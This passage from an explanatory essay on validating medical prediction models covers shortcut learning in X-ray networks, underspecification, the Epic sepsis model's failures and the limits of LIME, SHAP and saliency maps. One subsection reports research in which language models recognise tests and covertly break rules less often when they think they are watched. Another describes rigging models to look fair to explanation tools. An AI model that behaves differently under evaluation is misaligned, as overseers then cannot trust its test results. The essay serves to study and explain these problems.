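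The same is true of a drug that she has never taken, and of readable models as well as black boxes. A doctor who follows every step of the toy hospital score still learns only that the patient belongs to a group in which about 7 in 100 die.

Testing can also show how reliable a model's predictions are for a narrower group of patients. Suppose the sepsis model has issued 1,000 alerts with a predicted risk of around 73 per cent, and doctors recorded each time whether the patient looked well. Of the 200 patients who looked well, 60 developed sepsis, and of the other 800, 670 did. The alerts were correctly calibrated overall, since 730 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis. But for a patient who looks well, the doctor should estimate the risk at 30 per cent. She can learn this from the hospital's records without knowing why the model issued the alert.

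Testing a model on new data cannot establish how accurate it is for patients with a rare characteristic if there are too few of them to measure. For example, a model may rely heavily on temperature, and a patient may be taking a drug that suppresses fever. If the hospital has seen only three such patients, no test can reliably measure the model's accuracy for them. A doctor who knew how the model used temperature would realise that the predicted risk might be too low, although she would still have to guess by how much.

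Mangalam and Kiyono accept that a complex model may sometimes be the better choice. They imagine one that detects 85 per cent of cardiac arrests in advance, while a readable model with five variables detects 75 per cent. They would allow the complex model if serious attempts to build an equally good readable one had failed, if the gain was large, and if the hospital had thoroughly probed the model's behaviour. The probing they recommend includes changing one input at a time, examining the cases the model got wrong and checking its results in subgroups. These are all tests, and a doctor can do some of them at the bedside, for example by entering a higher temperature for the patient on the fever drug and seeing how the predicted risk changes.

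## How a model can pass its tests and fail in use

A margin of error such as Hoeffding's holds only for patients drawn from the same population as the test patients. Rudin and Carlson say that training data almost never come from exactly the population of interest, but that models typically work anyway if the difference isn't too large. A good score on held-back data doesn't show how large the difference is. Several well-studied models did very well on held-back data and much worse elsewhere, and researchers have learned a good deal about why.

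### X-ray networks that identified the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients, was 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

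Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent of those from NIH, the two training hospitals. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, had a c-statistic of 0.861. The published figures imply that about 92 per cent of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH. With ties counted as half, the rule's c-statistic is the average of these two shares, or 0.86.

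Knowing the hospital helps only in comparing patients from different hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on one hospital at a time, its c-statistic was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network was about as good in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and the misleading number was the 0.931. A doctor who relied on that number would have expected too much of the network even at Mount Sinai.

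To check whether the network could have used this shortcut, the team trained a second network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Radiographers place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. But most parts of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source, even without the token.

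The team then varied the shortcut deliberately. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent of patients overall had pneumonia but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The c-statistics were:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | New patients, same two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
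| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five networks' ranking in Indiana was the reverse of their ranking at the familiar hospitals. The exact order may be partly due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Still, a developer who chose among these networks by their results on held-back data would have chosen the one that did worst in Indiana.

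The researchers established most of this through testing alone. They found the problem with the Indiana images and explained it with the five artificial sets, without having to understand the network's weights. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8). But the researchers had to go through the images by hand to notice that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had black and white reversed. A model built and used at a single hospital could exploit this difference, and would pass every test there until the hospital replaced its scanners.

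### COVID-19 detectors

In the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network from the same kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The 408 images of infected patients came from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 images of uninfected patients came from NIH. A network could therefore distinguish infected from uninfected patients by any consistent difference between the sources, even the lettering on the images. The team trained a second network on images from the region of Valencia in Spain, where the two groups of patients came from more similar sources.

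DeGrave and colleagues found that each network had a c-statistic above 0.99 on new images from its own sources. On the other network's images, one scored 0.76 and the other 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

The team considered other explanations before attributing the gap to shortcuts. The network's flexibility did not seem to be the cause, because simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a ready-made network, lost just as much performance. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so it probably didn't arise because pictures in scientific papers showed more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays.

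They then looked for the shortcuts. Heatmaps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers and the edges of the picture. The team also trained networks to redraw an uninfected patient's X-ray to look like an infected patient's. These networks clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also altered the markers and the edges.

Finally, the researchers swapped the corner markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The detector's estimate of the probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50 per cent. Its estimate for the infected patient fell only from nearly 100 to just under 99 per cent, so the marker was not the only thing that affected its predictions. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most a handful had as large an effect.

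Testing at another hospital had shown that the detectors were unreliable, but not what to fix. It also couldn't show that the remaining accuracy was genuine, because some shortcuts work in more than one place, as DeGrave and colleagues point out. If men in both datasets were more often infected than women, a network could gain accuracy in both by recognising men's chests, which networks can do well. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a tube as well. Treatment creates this pattern, as it created the asthma rule. A network that looked for tubes might pass its tests at many hospitals, then miss an untreated patient in the emergency department.

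DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not deploy such models without explanations of how they work. Their evidence only partly supports this. The most convincing evidence came from swapping markers, which requires no access to the network's workings. But a tester has to choose which of the many patches in an X-ray to swap, and the heatmaps helped narrow the choice.

People who rely on validation can answer that developers should test the data for shortcuts before training anything. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) does this with networks that respond to only one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate the positive cases from the negative ones, that property is a shortcut. The paper reports both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled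 by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method takes few resources and doesn't require a second hospital. But it can only find properties for which somebody has built a detector, and nobody would have built one for reversed black and white before seeing the Mount Sinai images.

### Models that differ only in a random number

The training data only partly determine what a network learns, so people who train on the same flawed images don't always get the same flawed model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. These models all belong to the Rashomon set, and an accidental detail of the training determines which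 one the developer gets.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

Suppose the early case counts show growth of 0.2 a day. Then β = 0.7 with D = 2 fits them perfectly (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2), and so does β = 0.3 with D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2). With the first pair, about 5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic, and with the second about 30 per cent, so a health ministry would plan very differently for each.

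More counts from the early weeks would pin down the growth rate but would not distinguish between the two pairs. The ministry needs a different kind of information, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious. Anyone can read this model in full, so the problem doesn't come from complexity.

With a neural network, the accidental detail may be the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to name the object in a photograph, using the same data and settings but a different seed for each. On the standard test, the networks were right 75.9 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

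The fall in average accuracy shows that pixelation is hard for all of these networks, which is an ordinary effect of distribution shift. The spread between networks also grew more than twentyfold, which is the sign of underspecification. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of the 50 would classify about 25 per cent of the pixelated images correctly and the worst about 14 per cent. A developer couldn't have used the standard test to tell them apart, because the team found no reliable correlation between the networks' results on that test and on the pixelated images.

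D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical networks. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, again changing only the seed. The networks' results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two networks whose predicted risks were almost equally well calibrated for the four familiar cameras differed markedly in calibration on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could therefore get a network that worked well or poorly on its images, and the developer's test report would not show which.

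Whether a model uses a shortcut can depend on the random seed used in training. Researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, then measured how closely each version's association of occupations with men or women followed the real shares in the American workforce. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All the versions were about equally accurate at judging similarity, so their accuracy didn't depend on the bias.

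More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that two cues for pneumonia, a cloudy lung and a portable scanner, agree in 999 of every 1,000 images from one hospital. If two networks each rely on one cue, the network with the better cue can be at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate, however many images the hospital adds. Training that minimises the average error therefore favours the better cue only slightly. At a clinic that uses portable scanners for everyone, the network that relies on the scanner would be useless because it would make the same prediction for every patient.

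Larger and more varied training data can make the typical network much more accurate without removing the differences between networks. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with 30 networks that started from one trained on 300 million images. Their average accuracy on pixelated photographs was 55.5 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for the smaller networks. But the standard deviation between networks was still 0.8 points, about nine times as large as on the standard test. On photographs with altered contrast it was 1.9 points, larger than for the smaller networks.

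Linear models have the same weakness. Geneticists predict traits by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants, and neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that any one of a group can be used in place of the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from these groups. The scores performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and a score's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). As with the two kidney tests, the choice between correlated features hardly affects the predictions until the correlation breaks down.

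D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. A developer can compare results between groups of patients, test on deliberately altered data, or change one detail of a case that shouldn't affect the output and see whether it does. A hospital that retrains its model every month with a new seed would have to repeat the stress tests every month, even if the accuracy stayed the same. Stress tests also help developers choose among equally accurate networks, but only for the conditions the tests include.

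### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also fail because the patients, the treatment or the records change after the test. Wan and colleagues describe three basic kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, for example because the hospital starts to admit older people. In a prior probability shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. In a concept shift, the risk for patients with the same features changes. If the toy hospital score gave the right risk at every age, it would still be accurate after older patients arrived, but a new drug that halved everyone's risk would make its predictions too high.

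The best-known failure of a widely used medical model involved predicting sepsis. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records that many American hospitals use, added a program that continually estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems and reported c-statistics between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

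In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the sepsis model had a c-statistic of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to the account of the study in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified only 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Staff would therefore have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

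Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The timing of predictions matters too. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found a c-statistic of 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Much of what the model detected seems to have been the tests and drugs doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports c-statistics from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

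Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the Michigan hospital had switched the alerts off in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and this caused so many false alerts.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes this model as a regression with fixed coefficients, so it was not a neural network. It was a black box only because its owner kept it private. Publishing the formula would have let doctors see that the model relied on their own orders, which is a real argument for openness, but they would still have needed data to learn that the model missed two thirds of the cases.

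In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.92. The second version is harder to interpret than the first but ranks patients better, though local training may be the reason. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false. Even a model that ranks patients well can produce mostly false alerts when the outcome is rare. If 5 per cent of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent of the others, only 22 per cent of its alerts are right. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model itself and find ways to suppress unnecessary alerts.

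### Simple scores also go out of date

EuroSCORE and the kidney-injury regression became less accurate over the years although their formulas stayed the same. A score can also become less accurate when it is used in a different place. Doctors can work out the Framingham risk of heart disease from a printed chart, which researchers developed using data from residents of a town in Massachusetts. In 2003 Brindle and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that the score predicted heart disease within ten years for 16.0 per cent of 6,643 British men, but 10.2 per cent developed it.

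Complex models can also perform worse over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) retested a network on a larger, more recent set of X-rays, and its c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.67. By then many patients had been vaccinated and the severity of the disease had changed, but the study could not determine how much each contributed.

Monitoring is the usual response to such changes. If a model overestimates every patient's risk by a similar proportion, a hospital can correct the predictions by comparing them with outcomes and rescaling them. For the British men, multiplying each Framingham risk by about 0.64 would correct the average. Rescaling uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for a neural network. It doesn't help if the model ranks patients badly, as the first Epic model did.

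A readable formula has an advantage when people know what has changed. If a laboratory adopts a new kidney test that gives higher readings, a doctor can see at once which terms of the toy score change and by how much. With a black box, the hospital would have to run old and new readings through the model to find out.

Monitoring also takes time. If a model's error rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, a hospital needs the outcomes of about 400 patients to have a good chance of noticing, and around 32 of those patients will have had wrong predictions. If the outcome is death within thirty days, the hospital must also wait a month for each result.

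### Language models that recognise a test

An advanced language model reads a whole situation in words, and tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company or an overly convenient temptation. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the results are not a fair sample of its behaviour in use. A risk score can't change its behaviour in this way, because it receives the same kind of numbers in a test as on the ward.

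Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training without anyone intending it.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model had a c-statistic of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Developers and outside testers also count how often a model mentions during a test that it may be in one. In their reports from 2025 and 2026, this happened in around a tenth of test conversations to more than half, depending on the model and the test. These counts can miss a model that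 recognises a test without mentioning it. Partly for this reason, researchers also look for signs of recognition inside the network.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning referred to a test, and more often when the researchers removed those references.

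If a model recognises a share r of its tests, then

measured rate of bad behaviour = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of situations it takes to be real and in 0.5 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.3 per cent, less than half the rate in use. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the 2.3 per cent more precisely.

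Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use, and developers can monitor a sample of real conversations after release. Both reduce the problem. But the most serious situations are rare in ordinary use, and testers can't safely create real ones, so artificial tests are hardest to replace for those situations.

### Conditions nobody thought to test

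Better testing would have caught many of these failures early. Testing at a second hospital revealed the X-ray networks' failures, and a local trial would have revealed the first Epic model's before any doctor relied on it. Developers often skip such tests. Mangalam and Kiyono cite analyses of medical devices cleared by American regulators, and many of these devices had evidence only from old records at a single site.

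Stress tests cover only the conditions their designers list, and no list can be complete. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the scanner is portable or the patient is pregnant, have more than a million combinations. A trial on real patients in ordinary care partly avoids this problem because it includes whatever conditions occur at the time, even those nobody anticipated. If one patient in 50 has an unusual scan that the model misreads, a trial of 10,000 patients will include about 200 of them, and the model's errors on their scans will count towards the total.

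A trial can't include conditions that are too rare to turn up or that don't exist yet. No trial of a sepsis model in 2018, however large and well designed, could have included a patient with COVID-19.

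## Explanations added to a complex model after training

DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to narrow down which patches of an X-ray to swap. A heatmap displays feature attributions as a picture. People compute these attribution scores after training, usually for one prediction at a time, without changing the model. The European Union's AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output, but according to Haufe and colleagues, explanation methods only seem to meet this requirement.

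### What the methods compute

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model near one case. Suppose a neural network gives a patient a 20 per cent risk of dying. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the method, it makes many altered copies of the patient by adding random noise to the features and runs the network on each copy. It then looks for the linear model that minimises

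Σ closeness of copy × (network's output − linear model's output)² + penalty for complexity

The sum runs over all the copies, and the penalty grows with the number of non-zero coefficients, which are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.3 for breathing rate means that, among copies close to this patient, each extra breath per minute raises the network's predicted risk by about 0.3 points.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. With d features, the score of feature j is

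Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the network's output when the features in S take the patient's values and the rest take values from comparison patients.

Here is an example with two features. The patient breathes fast and has low blood oxygen, and the comparison patient has neither sign.

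| Signs the network receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Fast breathing only | 6% |
| Low oxygen only | 8% |
| Both | 20% |

With two features, the weight in the formula is always ½, so the scores are

fast breathing: ½ × (6 − 2) + ½ × (20 − 8) = 8

low oxygen: ½ × (8 − 2) + ½ × (20 − 6) = 10

Separately, the two signs raise the risk by 4 and 6 points. Together they raise it by 18, the difference between this patient's risk and the comparison patient's. The formula splits the extra 8 points equally, so the signs' contributions are 8 and 10 points, which add up to 18.

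The scores depend on the comparison patient. If that patient also had low oxygen but breathed normally, fast breathing would get 12 points and low oxygen none. Yet giving the original patient normal oxygen would still lower the predicted risk from 20 to 6 per cent. Software usually averages over a sample of training patients instead of using a single comparison patient. It also has to estimate the sum, because 20 features have more than a million subsets.

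For images, many methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. A saliency map displays these rates as a picture. When a network's predicted probability is close to 1, it may hardly change in response to any pixel, including those that made it so high. Integrated gradients addresses this by moving in small steps from a blank image to the real one and adding up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network.

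### Credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and LIME approximately recovers them. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the average. All three methods are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the coefficients, and can give large weights to suppressor variables.

Wilming and colleagues worked out what many methods return for their two-feature example, in which x₂ has no association with the outcome but helps remove noise from x₁. In the earlier case, where x₁ = −0.3 and x₂ = −1, the model correctly classified the example as +1. SHAP gives x₁ a score of −0.21 and x₂ +0.71, so a reader would probably conclude that x₂ was the evidence for +1. The scores describe the calculation correctly, but they don't show that x₂ only corrected a misleading reading of x₁.

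In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues list eleven methods and variants that credit suppressors, including LIME, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features. A few methods correctly give x₂ a score of zero, but all of them use the correlations in the data, so someone who has only the model can't apply them. One of them plots the model's average output among cases with the same value of x₂, and the plot is flat.

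A popular check on attributions has the same weakness. Researchers delete a feature with a high score and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Deleting x₂ lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, so a method that gives x₂ a high score passes. A doctor may take this as confirmation that x₂ is a sign of the disease.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some saliency maps don't describe the network's calculation either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that explained what the original network had learned should change a great deal.

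Plain gradient maps changed when researchers randomised a network's layers, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several layers, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Someone who looked only at where that map was bright could have mistaken it for the map of a working network.

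The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the worst maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained network. If a map outlines the lungs in a chest X-ray, a radiologist may conclude that the network used that part of the image, but an edge detector would outline the lungs too.

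Whether a saliency map changes when the model's weights are randomized depends on the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps changed for every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified. Developers still use this check. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, the maps of a new image model changed considerably, as they should. But passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights. Plain gradients pass even though they assign importance to suppressor variables.

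### Faults that nobody suspected

Explanations would be most useful if they revealed faults that the inspector had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do by planting shortcuts in the training images. In one experiment, networks estimated children's stage of growth from hand X-rays, and the team pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background, and they also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

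A network counted as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images made it switch to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time. In sound networks, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

The team then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On tagged hand X-rays, maps of faulty networks made with four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so an inspector who knew about the tag could have seen it in the maps. But the maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dogs, the two ranges overlapped almost completely (0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81), so a bright tag was hardly evidence that the network relied on it. The maps didn't reliably reveal the blur even to someone looking for it.

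The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The median ratings were:

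| Support | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the explanations lowered the faulty network's rating by a point, but only to the middle of the scale. The influential images lowered the sound network's rating just as much. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV tended to reject the faulty network.

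In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a workshop paper partly from the company Tenyks, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They replaced the human inspector with a trained classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They used the explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to distinguish faulty networks from sound ones, then tested it on the rest. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heatmaps, depending on the shortcut, and 80 to 89 per cent of the time with influential training images.

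The explanations thus contained information about the faults, often in a form that people couldn't see. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the fault it was looking for, and a hospital that doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples. The result is a good reason to develop automatic detectors for known kinds of fault, but it doesn't show that explanations reveal unknown ones.

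### Models built to look fair

A developer can also use explanations to conceal a fault. Slack and colleagues imagine a company that must let a regulator inspect its model with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered copies of real cases, and many of these copies look unlike any real person. For example, a copy might combine a 19-year-old's age with a 60-year-old's criminal record.

The company can train a classifier to recognise such copies and then build a model that works like this:

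- If the case looks real, use the discriminatory rule.
- If the case looks like an altered copy, use a harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues built models that apply a discriminatory rule to real data but a harmless one to the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use to generate explanations, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions during official tests. They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County. The discriminatory rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, while the harmless rule used made-up features unrelated to race. The LIME and SHAP explanations generally made the resulting models look innocuous.

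Yet a regulator could easily expose this model by running it on real records and counting its predictions by race. Every African-American defendant would get one prediction and everyone else the other. The trick works against people who examine the explanations instead of the predictions. Researchers have also worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but a regulator who relies on one has to hope that the company hasn't found a way around it.

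### A limit on what the scores can show

A doctor can't infer from a high positive score for temperature that a lower temperature would reduce the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves this for every method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison cases. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function.

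A model with a single feature shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose two networks predict risk from temperature alone. Both predict a 20 per cent risk for a patient at 38°C and average 12 per cent over the comparison patients, so temperature has a score of 20 − 12 = 8 in each. But near 38°C, predicted risk may rise with temperature in one network and fall in the other, as long as their predictions at other temperatures keep both averages at 12 per cent. A reader therefore cannot tell from the score whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the patient's predicted risk.

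The theorem extends this to many features. Take any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours near the patient, such as rising and falling. Let its sensitivity be the chance that it recognises a rising network, and its specificity the chance that it recognises a falling one, each measured on the network where the rule does worst. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

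Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would reach exactly 1.

The proof requires the feature to vary continuously around the patient's value, and the comparison data to include values outside the neighbourhood in question, even if only from a single training case. The set of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the patient with a simple bent line elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their scores do reveal the direction.

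The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was about as good as guessing.

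Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A doctor who wants to know whether a lower temperature would reduce the predicted risk can enter a lower temperature. To find out whether a network responds to a feature anywhere in a range, she can try random values. If it responds in a tenth of the range, 22 values will reveal this with a probability of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent. The number of trials needed grows quickly when features have to change together. In the team's example, testing for a watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, which a computer can manage easily for most models.

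### The dispute in medicine

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanations offer doctors a "false hope". If a heatmap highlights part of a lung, the doctor learns which area influenced the prediction but not which feature of that area mattered. She is likely to assume it was the feature she would have looked for. They accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but rejected them as a reason to trust a single prediction and preferred thorough validation.

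The same year, Boris Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* that an explanation produced afterwards may not give the real reasons for a black box's prediction, so it offers only an illusion of understanding. They wanted regulators to focus on evidence that a system is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate.

Later reviews repeat many of these concerns. *To explain or not to explain?* warns, like the Utrecht paper, that clinicians may take explanations to show causes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that people often use explanations to restore confidence when a model is applied to patients unlike those in its training data, but that unstable explanations can add to the uncertainty.

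*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a reply by Giovanni Cinà and colleagues, accepts most of the technical criticisms but denies that they justify abandoning explanations. It points out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that they should abandon significance tests. It also argues that a hospital does not have to choose between explanation and validation.

Cinà and colleagues think Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images. A doctor can't interpret a single pixel, but she knows what glucose and body mass index mean, so she can judge whether it makes sense that they influenced a prediction. This distinction is fair, and it removes the doubt about what information the model used. The other problems remain, because glucose may be a suppressor, and its SHAP score may not show whether higher glucose would raise or lower the risk.

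They also defend explanations as a way to monitor a model in use. If a doctor reports an odd reason for one prediction, the hospital may discover a problem that affects many patients. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in different units and nobody converts the model's inputs. Creatinine might suddenly dominate the scores, and a doctor could notice this weeks before there were enough outcomes to show that the predictions had worsened. A program that compared creatinine values from week to week would also detect the change, but only if somebody had thought to set it up.

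Their argument about development is harder to assess. Trials are slow and expensive, and Cinà and colleagues claim, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. Some of those models may have been sound, since experts also reject findings that are surprising but true.

*The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* argues that performance figures alone can't ensure that a model is fair. That is true of a single overall figure, but separate results for each group can reveal unequal treatment, as they would for the rigged model of defendants. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* describes all current approaches as somewhat unsatisfactory, but still argues that doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were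 crucial to an output.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has defined a correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues complain that the paper introducing LIME never specified which features the method should highlight, so whatever LIME returns counts as the answer. They ask researchers to turn a user's question into a formal problem before designing a method, then to analyse the method mathematically and test it on data where they know the right answer, such as brain scans with artificial lesions added.

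Haufe and colleagues suggest that, for many purposes, a feature should at a minimum have a statistical association with the outcome to receive a significant score. This requirement would suit a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but not a developer who wants to know which features the model needs. They also note that generally no method can determine from hospital records alone whether changing an input would help a patient.

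### Finding faults and certifying models

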